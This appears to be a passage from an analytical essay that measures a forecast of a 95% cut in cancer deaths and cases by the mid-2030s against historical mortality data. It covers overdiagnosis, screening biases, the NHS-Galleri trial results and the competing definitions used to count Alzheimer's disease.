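Researchers at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) then checked whether the country was on course. Using death-certificate data for 2000 to 2019, they calculated the age-standardised rate for each year and looked for changes in the trend. The rate had fallen by 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2015 and by 2.3% a year from 2016 to 2019. If it kept falling by 2.3% a year, it would be 44% lower in 2047 than in 2022. Halving it over that period would require a fall of 2.7% a year. *Analysis Shows Cancer Death Rates Must Decline Faster to Reach ‘Moonshot’ Goal* (Jungmeyer, 2023) covers the conference presentation of these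 results by Meredith Shiels, who led the study.

The formula above gives the same answers. The gap between 2.3% and 2.7% looks trivial, but the team thought that closing it would take wider use of known measures as well as new strategies for several cancers. They concentrated on six cancers that caused 57% of US cancer deaths in 2019, and the National Cancer Institute's *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden’s Cancer Moonshot goal* lists how each death rate had been changing:

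- lung, down 4.7% a year (2014–2019)
- colorectal, down 2.0% (2010–2019)
- breast, down 1.2% (2013–2019)
- prostate, down 0.6% (2013–2019), after falling by 3.4% a year until 2013
- liver, down 0.5% (2016–2019), after rising for decades
- pancreas, up 0.2% (2006–2019)

Lung cancer accounted for much of the fall in death rates. The team recommended mostly familiar measures: less smoking, more colonoscopies, wider use of hormone therapy against breast cancer, and more testing and treatment for the hepatitis viruses that cause liver cancer. Shiels's colleague Neal Freedman added that new blockbuster drugs or excellent screening tests "would do a lot" to help.

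The 44% figure now looks optimistic because it assumes that the pace of decline in four good years will continue for twenty-five. If the death rate instead fell by 1.5% a year, the average for 2014–2023, it would be only about 31% lower by 2047.

The Moonshot's goal of a 50% cut in 25 years means halving the death rate once. Amodei's 95% cut means halving it a little more than four times, or about once every two years and four months, which is about eleven times the Moonshot's pace. People who work on cancer for the government regard the slower goal as ambitious and possibly out of reach. They might be wrong about what AI can do, and few of them were thinking about it in 2023, but the comparison gives some idea of how surprised they would be if Amodei's forecast came true.

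### The fastest falls on record

The death rate from a major disease has fallen by 26% a year before, but only for a short time. In the United States, deaths from HIV dropped from about 43,100 in 1995 to 31,100 in 1996, 16,500 in 1997 and 13,400 in 1998. Doctors had begun giving patients combinations of drugs that included a new class, the protease inhibitors, which stop the virus from maturing. The combinations worked in people who were already very ill, and many who had been preparing to die were able to go home.

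| Cause of death | Period | Total fall | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer, as the essay's figure requires** | **Ten years** | **95%** | **26%** |
| HIV, United States (number of deaths) | 1995–1998 | 69% | 32% |
| HIV, United States (number of deaths) | 1995–2005 | 71% | 12% |
| Melanoma, Americans aged 20–64 | 2013–2017 | 25% | 7% |
| Ischaemic heart disease, American women | 1999–2011 | 48% | 5.3% |
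| All cancers, South Korean men (predicted) | 2021–2026 | 20.5% | 4.5% |
| Lung cancer, American men | 2012–2024 | 42% | 4.4% |
| Leukaemia, American children | 1970 to late 2010s | Over 80% | About 4% |
| All cancers, Americans under 20 | 1969–2015 | 65% | 2.3% |

Even the fall in HIV deaths would have failed a 95% test. After 1998 the decline nearly stopped, because some people didn't know they were infected, some couldn't get the drugs or keep taking them, and in others the virus had become resistant. About 12,500 Americans died of HIV in 2005, ten years after the peak, and around 5,000 a year were still dying of it in the early 2020s. HIV was also an easier target than cancer in that one set of drugs could help nearly every patient, because HIV is a single virus and cancer is hundreds of diseases.

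Childhood leukaemia is probably the best-known success in cancer medicine. In the early 1960s it killed nearly every child who had it, and today about nine in ten children with the most common form survive. Doctors achieved this mostly by combining existing drugs and adjusting the doses in one trial after another. The death rate took about half a century to fall by more than 80%.

A fast fall in deaths can slow, as it did with heart disease. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports that deaths from blocked heart arteries fell by 5.3% a year among American women and 4.4% among men from 1999 to 2011. In men the decline then slowed to about 2% a year. So a steep decline in cancer deaths around 2030 would be encouraging, but it would not guarantee an equally steep decline over the next five years.

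The South Korean figure is the only one in the table that covers all cancers in adults. *Cancer mortality predictions for 2026 in selected Asian countries and Australia* forecasts that the cancer death rate among South Korean men will be 20.5% lower in 2026 than in 2020–2022, the largest decline among the six countries it covers. That is about three times as fast as the decline in the United States, but at that pace a 95% fall would still take about 65 years.

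Progress has also been fastest among the young, who account for few of the deaths. *Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults* projects that cancer mortality among men aged 25 to 49 in the European Union will fall 17.2% between 2019–2021 and 2026, or about 3% a year. Boscoe found in 2019 that Americans over 75 were dying of cancer at about the same rate as their grandparents had at that age. Cancer death rates can't fall by 95% without enormous progress in that group, and very old patients are often too frail for harsh treatment.

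### Why prevention would be too slow

Even perfect prevention would take a long time to lower the cancer death rate. A solid tumour often grows for years before anyone finds it, and patients may live for years after that. Many of the people who would die of cancer in 2035 on current trends therefore already have it.

Smoking is the best-documented example. David Siegel, a CDC epidemiologist who worked on the 2026 *Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer*, an official review of US trends, said the fall in smoking since 2001 had taken a "full 2-decade period" to produce today's lower death rates (Siegel (2026), in *Why Cancer Diagnoses Rise as Deaths Fall*). Over roughly that period, from 2004 to 2023, lung cancer death rates fell by 52% in men and 37% in women. That is a major public health success, and early detection and new drugs contributed to it, but the declines over those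 nineteen years were still far short of 95%.

Known methods of prevention could also avert only some cancers. The American Cancer Society estimates that at least 40% of new cancers in American adults are avoidable, including 19% associated with smoking, 8% with excess weight and 5% with alcohol. Even if every American had avoided every known avoidable risk for decades, more than half of today's cancers might still have occurred.

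A much better advance would be a pill that stops any new tumour from forming, taken by every adult in the country from 1 January 2031. It would not help people who already had tumours. At the start of 2025, about 18.6 million living Americans had had an invasive cancer at some point. Most were doing well, often many years after treatment. But if one in 600 people in a group that size died of cancer in 2035, those deaths would use up the allowance of 31,000, before counting anyone whose tumour was undiscovered when the pill arrived.

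A drug that also destroyed small tumours already in the body would work faster, and the essay's "cancer in its infancy" may refer to something like that. Better screening could help for a similar reason. Neither would do much for people whose cancer had already spread. Passing a mortality test by 2036 requires treatments that keep such people alive, as the HIV drugs did, and that are in wide use several years before then.

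### How good a test mortality is

The American Cancer Society calls death rates "the best measure of progress against cancer", because changes in detection affect them less than they affect case counts or survival rates. If doctors start finding many harmless tumours, new cases go up and survival appears to improve, but the death rate stays the same. Death rates are also hard to manipulate, because rich countries register practically every death. The American figures come from death certificates, so they don't depend on the cancer registries whose federal funding the society worries about. The main practical drawback is that final figures arrive about a year late.

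Death certificates are accurate enough to measure a fall of 20% or 50% in the cancer death rate, but they might not be accurate enough to measure a fall of 95%. About three million Americans die each year. If doctors in 2035 wrongly gave cancer as the underlying cause of 1% of deaths, then even if nobody had died of cancer, those errors would produce about 30,000 recorded cancer deaths, nearly as many as a 95% fall allows. A doctor might make this mistake when an old man with a history of lymphoma dies at home without a clear cause. Doctors might blame cancer less often once it had become rare, and cancer deaths wrongly attributed to other causes would offset some of these errors. Still, if the measured fall is between about 90% and 95%, the judge should have somebody check a sample of certificates against medical records before announcing that the forecast has failed.

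Other diseases can also affect the cancer death rate. If AI defeated heart disease too, as Amodei expects, many of the people it saved would live long enough to get cancer. Age-standardisation corrects for the larger number of old people, but not for the possibility that those saved from heart disease are frailer, or more often former smokers, than others their age. A severe epidemic can lower the cancer death rate by killing cancer patients before their cancer does. These effects are probably small next to a 95% cut, but they could matter if the threshold were 20% or 30%.

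The world figure is much less reliable than the American one. Many people in poor countries die without a certificate that gives a medical cause. Where good records are missing, IARC estimates cancer deaths from other data, such as local registries or figures from neighbouring countries. If a new treatment spread quickly through countries with poor records, the estimates could miss its effect for years. A judge could be confident about a 95% fall in the United States or Japan by 2036, but would have to rely partly on modelled estimates for the world as a whole.

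## New cancer cases, survival and cure

Amodei's 2024 essay applied its 95% reduction figure to new cancer cases as well as deaths. In the United States, that would mean about 106,000 new cases a year instead of the 2.1 million that the American Cancer Society projects for 2026. Worldwide, it would mean about a million instead of the 20.6 million that *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026) estimated for 2024.

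Better treatment cannot reduce the number of new cancer cases, even if it cures every patient. The number might rise slightly, since people cured of one cancer would live long enough to get another. The number of living Americans who have ever had cancer would also rise faster than it does now. That count is useless for judging the forecast because it is expected to rise anyway, and the AACR already projects that it will pass 22 million by 2035.

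### Where incidence stands

Between 2018 and 2022, the age-standardised incidence of cancer was about 498 per 100,000 among American men and 436 among women, according to the American Cancer Society. A 95% cut would lower these rates to about 25 and 22. About 39% of Americans develop an invasive cancer at some point in their lives.

The death rate has been falling for decades, but the AACR describes overall US incidence as stable in recent years. Lung cancer is becoming rarer as fewer people smoke, while cancers of the pancreas and uterus are becoming more common. Breast cancer incidence rose by about 1% a year from 2013 to 2022. If the recent overall trend continued to 2035, there would be almost no reduction in incidence.

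The number of new cases, like the number of deaths, can rise even if incidence at each age stays the same. On that assumption, Sung and colleagues project 34.4 million new cases worldwide in 2050, 67% more than in 2024. The increase comes entirely from larger and older populations, so anyone judging the forecast should use the age-standardised rate here too.

The headline US total of new cancer cases leaves out the two most common types of skin cancer, which rarely kill. It also leaves out most in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the layer of tissue where they began. The American Cancer Society expects 60,730 in situ cancers of the breast ducts and 122,680 in situ melanomas to be diagnosed in 2026. Together, these are more than all the invasive cancers that would remain after a 95% cut, so any test of the forecast has to specify whether in situ cancers count.

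Incidence figures are also published later than death rates, because registries must gather reports from hospitals and laboratories. The society's 2026 edition covers deaths up to 2023 but cases only up to 2022. With the same delay, case figures for 2035 would appear in the 2039 edition.

### The rise in younger adults

About 12% of Americans with a new cancer diagnosis are under 50. That is roughly 250,000 people a year, more than twice the number of new cases that would remain across all ages after a 95% cut. If AI prevented every new cancer in people aged 50 and over but none in younger people, incidence would still be above the target.

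Researchers at the National Cancer Institute examined 33 types of cancer in the United States from 2010 to 2019 and found that 14 became more common in people under 50, although the total cancer rate in that age group did not rise. The incidence of colorectal cancer, which has attracted the most attention, rose by 2.9% a year among Americans under 50 from 2013 to 2022, while the rate for all ages fell by about 1% a year. *Trends in early-onset cancer incidence rates in the Nordic countries (2003–2022)* also reports increases at ages 20 to 49 in 12 of 18 cancer types.

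Some researchers, including Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School, think that most of this rise comes from doctors detecting cancers that would previously have gone undiagnosed. Patel's team studied the eight cancers whose incidence had grown fastest among Americans under 50 since 1992. Diagnoses of these cancers roughly doubled, but their combined death rate was 5.9 per 100,000 in both 1992 and 2022, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's summary, *What If Early Cancer Rise Isn't What It Seems?* Deaths rose only for colorectal and endometrial cancer.

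But a flat death rate doesn't prove this. If twice as many people get a cancer and better treatment halves their risk of dying from it, the death rate stays the same. *Does childhood obesity foreshadow a future time-bomb*, a paper on obesity and cancer, makes this objection and attributes the lack of extra deaths to earlier detection and better treatment.

The stage of the new cancers helps to separate the two explanations. Stages range from 1, a small tumour in one place, to 4, a cancer that has reached distant organs. Harmless tumours found by chance are nearly always at an early stage. *Cancer trends in England in younger adults from 2001-2023* (Berrington de Gonzalez, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnoses at ages 20 to 49 in 2013 and 2023. Thyroid cancer had increased only at early stages, as one would expect if doctors were finding harmless tumours. Breast cancer, ovarian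 cancer, melanoma and Hodgkin lymphoma had increased only at late stages, which extra testing does not easily explain. Better scans may explain part of the late-stage increase, because they reveal spread that doctors would once have missed.

In England, as in the United States, colorectal and endometrial cancer were the only types with rising deaths as well as rising incidence. The increase in these two cancers is almost certainly real. The increase in thyroid cancer mostly isn't, and it is still unclear whether the increase in breast cancer is real.

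### What could lower incidence

Avoiding smoking and the other known risks would not come close to meeting Amodei's target. It might still leave more than half of today's American cancer cases, and the target allows only 5%.

Vaccines against HPV and hepatitis B prevent cervical cancer and many liver cancers by stopping the infections that cause them, but they reduce new cases slowly. Infections cause roughly one in eight cancers worldwide and a smaller share in rich countries.

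Doctors can also prevent some cancers by removing polyps during a colonoscopy and treating abnormal cervical cells found by screening. This works faster than vaccination, but colorectal and cervical cancers make up only 8% of new American cases, and no comparable procedure exists for most other types.

Reaching 95% by 2036 would therefore take something new, such as the drugs against very early tumours that Amodei hoped for in his essay. Whether such drugs lowered *measured* incidence would depend on how doctors used them. Suppose every adult took a yearly pill that destroyed any tiny tumours before anyone detected them. Registries would record very few cancers. Now suppose everyone had a yearly blood test instead, and only people with a positive result and a confirmed tumour took the pill. Just as few people would become ill, but registries would count every confirmed invasive tumour as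 a new case, including many that would never have caused trouble, so incidence would rise. Judged by incidence alone, the first programme would succeed and the second would fail, although patients would be equally well off.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. The tumour is real and looks like cancer under a microscope, but it grows so slowly, if at all, that without the test the patient would have died of something else and never known about it. Doctors usually can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, and they treat nearly all of them.

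South Korea is the standard example. Its government began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra for about $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014) that doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate by 2011. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed that year, yet deaths had stayed between about 300 and 400 a year over the preceding decade. Deaths should have risen if the extra cancers had been dangerous, or fallen if finding them early had saved many lives.

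In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly warned against scans for thyroid cancer. Within a year, thyroid operations fell by about a third, and diagnoses fell by roughly as much. Diagnoses fell because fewer people were being scanned, not because anyone had learned to prevent the disease. The number of new cases has since risen again. *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea* reports 35,440 for 2023, when thyroid cancer was still the country's most common cancer.

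Differences between countries show a similar effect. Thyroid cancer incidence is more than seven times as high in more developed countries as in less developed ones, according to Sung and colleagues. The world had about 959,000 new cases of it in 2024 but only 48,000 deaths. For prostate cancer, more developed countries have 34.9 new cases per 100,000 men and less developed ones have 13.1, but the death rates are close, at 7.4 and 6.9. Much of the gap in cases probably comes from testing, though some must reflect real differences in risk, and worse treatment keeps deaths high in poor countries. As poorer countries acquire more scanners and laboratories, their recorded incidence is likely to rise, whether or not cancer becomes more common.

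Even a low rate of overdiagnosis could decide whether the forecast is met. About 120 million Americans are 50 or older. If AI-assisted scans and blood tests found one harmless tumour a year for every 1,000 of them, that would add 120,000 cases, enough to miss the 95% target even if dangerous cancers had vanished.

### Blood tests for many cancers at once

The leading test of this kind is Galleri, made by the American company Grail. Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and these fragments carry different chemical marks from those on DNA from healthy cells. Galleri reads the marks to detect cancer and predict which organ it came from.

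NHS-Galleri, the first randomised trial of such a test to report results, enrolled more than 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England. Everyone gave three blood samples, a year apart, and continued with the usual screening. The laboratory tested the samples of one group, and the other group served as a control. In May 2026 the researchers announced that the trial had missed its main goal, a reduction in stage 3 and stage 4 cancers combined. The table's counts of all cancers come from The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*.

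| Outcome | Tested group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Stage 3 and 4 cancers combined (main goal) | No significant difference |
| Stage 4, in 12 types often found late | 9% fewer at the first test, 22% at the second, 26% at the third |
| Stage 1 and 2 cancers | 16% more |
| Cancers found by screening | 1,173 against 290 |
| Cancers diagnosed in an emergency | 20% fewer |
| All cancers diagnosed | 3,637 against 3,400 |

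The fall in stage 4 cancers is the most encouraging result, since few patients recover once a cancer has spread that far. Reducing stage 4 cancers was a secondary goal, but the researchers chose it in advance, and the effect grew with each round. Stage 3 diagnoses also rose, especially at the first test. The most favorable explanation is that the test caught some cancers at stage 3 that would otherwise have reached stage 4.

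That still doesn't show that Galleri saves lives. In a British trial of about 200,000 women, screening for ovarian cancer cut stage 4 diagnoses by about a quarter but did not reduce deaths from the disease. Screening caught aggressive tumours a little earlier, but they still killed the women. Galleri might do better because it looks for many cancers, some of which have more effective treatments, but the analysis of deaths in its trial is still a few years away.

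Doctors found 237 (7%) more cancers in the tested group than in the control group. They would probably have found some of these a year or two later without the test, so the control group should catch up to some extent after the testing ends. Any difference that is permanent is overdiagnosis. The researchers plan to use another 12 months of data to see whether the test found cancers earlier, and longer follow-up could show how much of the difference remains.

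If health services introduced tests like this around 2030, the tests would raise recorded incidence just before a judge needed the figures. They would also raise survival rates, whether or not they helped patients.

### Five-year survival

Five-year relative survival is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, divided by the share expected to be alive among people of the same age, sex and race in the general population. If 63% of patients are alive after five years and the expected share is 90%, relative survival is 63/90, or 70%.

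The latest American five-year survival rate for all cancers combined is 70%, based on people diagnosed from 2015 to 2021. The American Cancer Society calls this a milestone, since the rate was 49% in the mid-1970s. Survival varies widely by type of cancer, and the five-year rate for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, is 6%.

| Cancer | Diagnosed 1975–77 | Diagnosed 2015–21 | 2015–21, still in the original organ | 2015–21, spread to distant organs |
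|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 68% | 98% | Over 99% | 38% |
| Thyroid | 92% | 98% | Over 99% | 50% |
| Breast (women) | 75% | 92% | Over 99% | 33% |
| Cervix | 69% | 68% | 91% | 20% |
| Colon and rectum | 50% | 65% | 91% | 15% |
| Lung | 12% | 28% | 65% | 10% |
| Liver | 3% | 22% | 38% | 3% |
| Pancreas | 3% | 13% | 44% | 3% |

Survival figures reflect some real progress, but survival is measured from the date of diagnosis, so earlier diagnosis can raise it without anyone living longer.

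If a man's cancer will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do, the date of his diagnosis determines whether he counts as a five-year survivor. If he is diagnosed at 67, because he has begun to cough, he survives for three years and isn't counted. If a scan finds the same tumour when he is 60, he survives for ten years and is counted, but he lives no longer and knows about his cancer for seven more years. Statisticians call this lead-time bias. If every patient in a country were like him, widespread scanning could raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without preventing any deaths.

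Screening also tends to find the less dangerous tumours, an effect called length bias. Suppose 100 people a year develop a fast-growing tumour, which a scan can detect for six months before symptoms appear, and another 100 develop a slow one, which a scan can detect for four years. On any given day, 50 people have a detectable fast tumour without symptoms and 400 have a slow one. If everybody had a scan that day, eight out of nine tumours found would be slow. Patients whose cancer turned up on a scan would live longer than those who went to the doctor with symptoms, even if treatment did nothing for either group.

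Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which the tumour would never cause symptoms. Suppose 1,000 people a year develop a dangerous cancer and 400 of them are alive five years later, so five-year survival is 40%. If screening then also finds harmless tumours in 1,000 other people, all of whom live, survival rises to 70% (1,400 out of 2,000), even though 600 people still die.

Prostate cancer came close to this. Its five-year survival rose from 68% for men diagnosed in 1975–77 to 97% for those diagnosed in 1995–97. Between those periods, American doctors began testing healthy men's blood for PSA, a protein that the prostate produces. The death rate was somewhat higher in the mid-1990s than in the mid-1970s. It fell a great deal afterwards, when five-year survival could hardly rise any further.

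Survival rates can also fail to reflect progress against a cancer. Cervical cancer survival has barely changed in nearly half a century, but the American death rate from it has more than halved, mainly because screening lets doctors remove abnormal cells before they turn into cancer. The women who benefited never developed cancer, so they aren't counted in the survival rate.

*Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* (Welch et al., 2000) compared changes in five-year survival with changes in death rates for the 20 most common types of solid tumour in the United States between 1950 and 1995. Survival improved for all 20, by between 3 percentage points (pancreas) and 50 (prostate), while death rates fell for 12 types and rose for 8. The correlation between the two changes was 0.00, so a cancer's gain in survival gave no indication of whether fewer people were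 dying of it. Larger gains in survival tended to go with larger increases in incidence, as one would expect if doctors were finding more early and harmless tumours.

In 2010 the economist Frank Lichtenberg objected that Welch's team had not allowed for changes in incidence. If a cancer becomes more common for a real reason, such as smoking, deaths can rise even while treatment improves. After adjusting for incidence, he found a strong relation between better survival and lower mortality in American and Australian data. But some of the incidence he adjusted for came from more testing, so the adjustment doesn't cleanly separate better treatment from earlier diagnosis.

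Lichtenberg's result is a good reason not to dismiss survival figures altogether, but it doesn't make them a good test of Amodei's forecast. Interpreting a change in survival requires incidence and mortality data, so a judge might as well use the mortality data directly.

### What it means to cure a group of patients

Doctors are often reluctant to tell a patient that she is cured, because a few surviving cancer cells could start the disease again. Statisticians can avoid this problem by looking at a whole group of patients. They consider the group statistically cured when its death rate has returned to that of comparable people without the disease.

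The usual way to estimate how many patients reach this state is the mixture cure model, which treats patients as a mixture of two groups, those who are cured and those who will eventually die of the cancer if nothing else kills them first. Relative survival after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)*S*u(*t*)

where *p* is the share of patients who are cured and *S*u(*t*) is the survival of the rest. As time passes, *S*u(*t*) falls towards zero and the curve flattens out at *p*.

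If a cancer's cured share *p* is 0.6 and half of the remaining uncured patients die every two years, then *S*u after five years is 0.5^2.5, or about 0.18. Overall five-year survival is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.67, seven percentage points above the cured share. Overall survival falls to 0.61 after ten years and is very close to 0.60 after fifteen.

Suppose a new drug doubles the time uncured patients live but cures nobody. Half of the uncured patients still alive now die every four years, *S*u(5) rises to 0.42, and five-year survival rises from 67% to 77%, while the cured share stays at 60%. The drug would be valuable, but anybody who took five-year survival as the cure rate would conclude that it had cured one patient in ten.

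Survival can improve greatly without a cure for most patients, as it has with chronic myeloid leukaemia. According to the AACR, five-year survival rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, largely because of drugs that block the protein driving the disease. Most patients have to keep taking these drugs.

In *Cancer cure for 32 tumour types* (2020), Dal Maso and colleagues applied the mixture model to 7.2 million European patients. They estimated that 94% of patients with testicular cancer were cured, 66% with breast cancer and 63% with prostate cancer, but fewer than 10% with lung, liver or pancreatic cancer. The patients were under 75 and were diagnosed between 1990 and 2007, before most immunotherapy drugs existed, so the figures for some cancers would be higher today. It is hard to know how much higher, because the method needs many years of follow-up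 to find where the curve flattens.

Breast cancer shows why five years is often too short. More than 80% of European patients in that period were alive after five years, well above the 66% classed as cured in the model. In the United States, relative survival is now 92% after five years and 86% after ten. Most breast cancers grow in response to the hormone oestrogen, and cells from such a tumour can lie dormant in the bones or elsewhere for a decade or more before growing again. Pan and colleagues (2017) followed women with this type of cancer who had taken hormone-blocking drugs for five years and then had no sign of disease. Over the next 15 years, the cancer came back in a distant part of the body in 13% of those who had started with a small tumour and no affected lymph nodes, and in 41% of those who had started with a larger tumour and four to nine affected nodes.

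Statistical cure can also understate what medicine has achieved. If a treatment destroys every cancer cell but shortens patients' lives in another way, the group's death rate may never return to normal. Chemotherapy and radiation, for example, can damage the heart and cause new cancers many years later. *Difference in excess late mortality between early-onset and late-onset cancer survivors* points out that people often treat five-year survival as a sign of cure, although long-term survivors still die at a higher rate than the general population, and that this excess has hardly changed. Intensive treatment may be part of the reason in younger patients. Gentler treatments could therefore raise the measured cure rate without destroying more tumours.

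### Which measures could decide the forecast

Incidence should count in the verdict, because the essay's standard includes it and a disease has to be rare to be a relic. It is better evidence of success than of failure, because more testing usually makes incidence look worse than it is. A measured fall of 95% would therefore be very convincing, provided that doctors had not stopped looking, as many did in South Korea. The judge could check this by confirming that screening rates had not dropped and that deaths had fallen too.

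If deaths have fallen by 95% but incidence has not, the next thing to check is the rate of stage 4 diagnoses, which harmless tumours barely affect. If stage 4 cancer has become very rare, most of the remaining cases are tumours that doctors caught early or did not need to find. The forecast has still missed the essay's target for incidence, and the verdict should record that, but it is much closer to the truth than the incidence figure alone suggests. If stage 4 diagnoses are still common, doctors have become very good at treating cancer but have not made it rare.

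Survival and cure rates can help explain a change in deaths, but they shouldn't decide whether the forecast was right. Even someone defending only the weaker claim that a cure existed would have trouble using these rates to show it by 2036. Patients who start a new treatment in 2033 will not reach the five-year mark until 2038, and for many breast cancers, five years is too early to say that a patient is cured.

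## Counting Alzheimer's disease in a population

Doctors usually diagnose cancer by examining tissue under a microscope, and registries collect the results. Alzheimer's is harder to count because doctors rarely take tissue from a living brain, the disease begins so gradually that its onset is hard to date, and many people who have it never get a diagnosis. Specialists also disagree about what the disease is. Depending on the definition, between 4 million and 19 million older Americans have it.

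### Alzheimer's and dementia

Dementia is a loss of memory, language or other mental abilities severe enough to interfere with daily life. Alzheimer's disease is one of its causes. In a brain with Alzheimer's, fragments of the protein beta-amyloid clump into plaques outside the nerve cells, and an abnormal form of the protein tau forms tangles inside them. Other kinds of dementia come from damaged blood vessels or from deposits of different proteins.

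Most old people with dementia have more than one of these problems at once. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures*, a yearly report from a US charity, describes autopsies of 447 people whose symptoms had looked like Alzheimer's. Only 3% had plaques and tangles and no other damage. Another 82% had plaques and tangles along with the changes of at least one other dementia, and 15% had a different kind of dementia altogether. If a drug had kept all 447 brains free of plaques and tangles, the 15% would still have become just as ill, and some of the 82% would have too, perhaps a few years later. Dementia could therefore still be common in 2036 even if Alzheimer's were gone.

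### Do people without symptoms have the disease?

In people with rare mutations that nearly always cause Alzheimer's, amyloid starts to build up about 19 years before symptoms are expected. Doctors can now detect such changes through biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease in blood, spinal fluid or brain scans. Specialists therefore have to decide whether a person with amyloid plaques but a normal memory has Alzheimer's.

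A workgroup convened by the same charity decided that she does. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) treats one abnormal result on a "Core 1" biomarker, the kind that changes early, as enough for a diagnosis. Symptoms determine only the stage. People at stage 1 have an abnormal biomarker test but no symptoms, and those at stage 2 have declined slightly but still score normally on cognitive tests. Stage 3 is roughly mild cognitive impairment, in which people have noticeable trouble with memory or thinking but can still look after themselves. Stages 4 to 6 are mild, moderate and severe dementia.

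The International Working Group, a rival panel of specialists, requires matching symptoms as well as biomarker evidence. It regards people with an abnormal test and normal cognition as only "at risk". According to *From clinical judgment to biology* (2026), the group's reasons are that many such people will never develop symptoms and that results vary with the test and the laboratory. Frisoni (2026), writing from the group's point of view in *International Work Group (IWG)*, insists that the differences are not "just semantics".

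Both sides accept that, for now, doctors should diagnose Alzheimer's only in people with symptoms, as *Provider and patient perspectives on the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) points out. But the number of cases to be eliminated depends heavily on how the disease is defined. The table uses the Alzheimer's Association's rough estimates.

| What counts as a case | Americans aged 65 or over, 2026 |
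|---|---|
| Dementia that looks like Alzheimer's, without a biomarker test | 7.4 million |
| Dementia with Alzheimer's biomarkers | 4.4 million |
| Dementia or mild cognitive impairment with Alzheimer's biomarkers (close to the International Working Group's definition) | 8.6 million |
| Alzheimer's biomarkers, with or without symptoms (the 2024 workgroup's definition) | About 19 million |

The 19 million includes 8 to 9 million people with no symptoms and about 2 million who feel their memory is getting worse but score normally on tests. The 4.4 million is probably too low. It seems to come from multiplying 7.4 million by 60%, which is the share of people with *any* dementia who had Alzheimer's biomarkers in a Norwegian study. Among people whose dementia looks like Alzheimer's, autopsies and drug trials have found that 15% to 30% don't have the disease, which would leave 5.2 to 6.3 million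 who do.

If a pill kept everyone with plaques free of symptoms for life but didn't affect the plaques, it would end new cases of Alzheimer's under the International Working Group's definition but prevent none under the workgroup's definition. A judge who went by amyloid alone might also count patients as free of the disease while their dementia got worse, because existing drugs clear amyloid from most patients' brains within 18 months but only slow their decline.

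The International Working Group's definition is better for judging this forecast. Most people fear Alzheimer's because it destroys the mind, and they would consider the disease gone if it stopped doing so, whatever a brain scan showed. The workgroup's definition may still be more useful for research, since a preventive treatment has to reach people before they have symptoms.

### How blood tests could change the count

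As plaques build up, the blood level of p-tau217, a form of tau, rises. Until recently, doctors who wanted evidence of Alzheimer's in a living patient needed an expensive brain scan or a sample of spinal fluid. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first blood test for the disease. The test compares p-tau217 with a form of amyloid, and is for specialists to use on people aged 50 or over who already have symptoms.

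Cheap tests will probably raise the number of recorded cases, because so many people with early symptoms have no diagnosis. By one estimate, only 8% of older Americans with mild cognitive impairment have been diagnosed with it. If that share also holds for the 4.2 million whose impairment comes from Alzheimer's, about 340,000 of them have a diagnosis on record. Testing that raised the share to half would add nearly 1.8 million recorded cases without any more people being ill. Testing people without symptoms could add millions more, many of them overdiagnoses, like those of harmless tumours in cancer screening.

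Some of the new cases would also be false positives. *Prevalence of Alzheimer's disease pathology in the community* (Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) measured p-tau217 in 11,486 Norwegians aged 58 or over, using blood from a long-running health survey. The share with high levels rose from under 8% of people below 70 to 65% of those over 90. Among people aged 70 or over, about 10% had preclinical Alzheimer's (the biomarker without symptoms), another 10% had the biomarker with mild cognitive impairment, and another 10% had it with dementia. But the researchers estimated that only 77% of positive results in this age group were correct, and only 60% at ages 70 to 74, when the disease is rarer and false positives make up more of the total. Depending on age, between 14% and 28% of people had an intermediate result that was neither positive nor negative.

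Estimates of preclinical disease therefore vary widely. Aarsland and colleagues found it in about 8% of people aged 70 to 74, while an earlier review of studies put it at 22%. *Prevalence of high‐risk plasma p‐tau217 levels and 5‐year transition of risk status* (2026) reports high-risk levels in only 3.6% of people aged 70 to 72. Different cut-offs and volunteers could account for much of this variation. Changing a cut-off could raise or lower the number of cases counted by more than any drug has so far.

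Blood tests can also lower the count. In the Norwegian study, p-tau217 was low enough to rule out Alzheimer's in 19% of people with dementia. If doctors tested every patient, many who now have an Alzheimer's diagnosis would get a different one, and Alzheimer's would seem to decline while the number of people with dementia stayed the same. To avoid both errors, researchers could freeze blood samples in 2026 and test them alongside samples from 2035, using the same test and cut-off.

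### Models, death certificates and insurance claims

The figure of 7.4 million is an estimate. Researchers regularly examined a group of older Chicago residents, and statisticians applied the rates they found to the Census Bureau's national population projections. This method has the great advantage of including people whose doctors have missed the disease. But one part of Chicago may not resemble the rest of the United States, even after adjusting for its population. A national survey found that 10% of Americans aged 65 or over had dementia of any kind in 2016, whereas the Chicago rates imply that 11% have Alzheimer's dementia alone. The two studies must have used different thresholds for diagnosing dementia, unless one of them is wrong.

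The model's worse fault as a test of the forecast is that its figures could keep rising even if Alzheimer's became rare. It projects 8.5 million patients in 2030 and 11.2 million in 2040, or about 10 million in 2036, because the population is ageing. Unless researchers examine new people and update the rates, the charity could still publish a figure close to 10 million in 2036.

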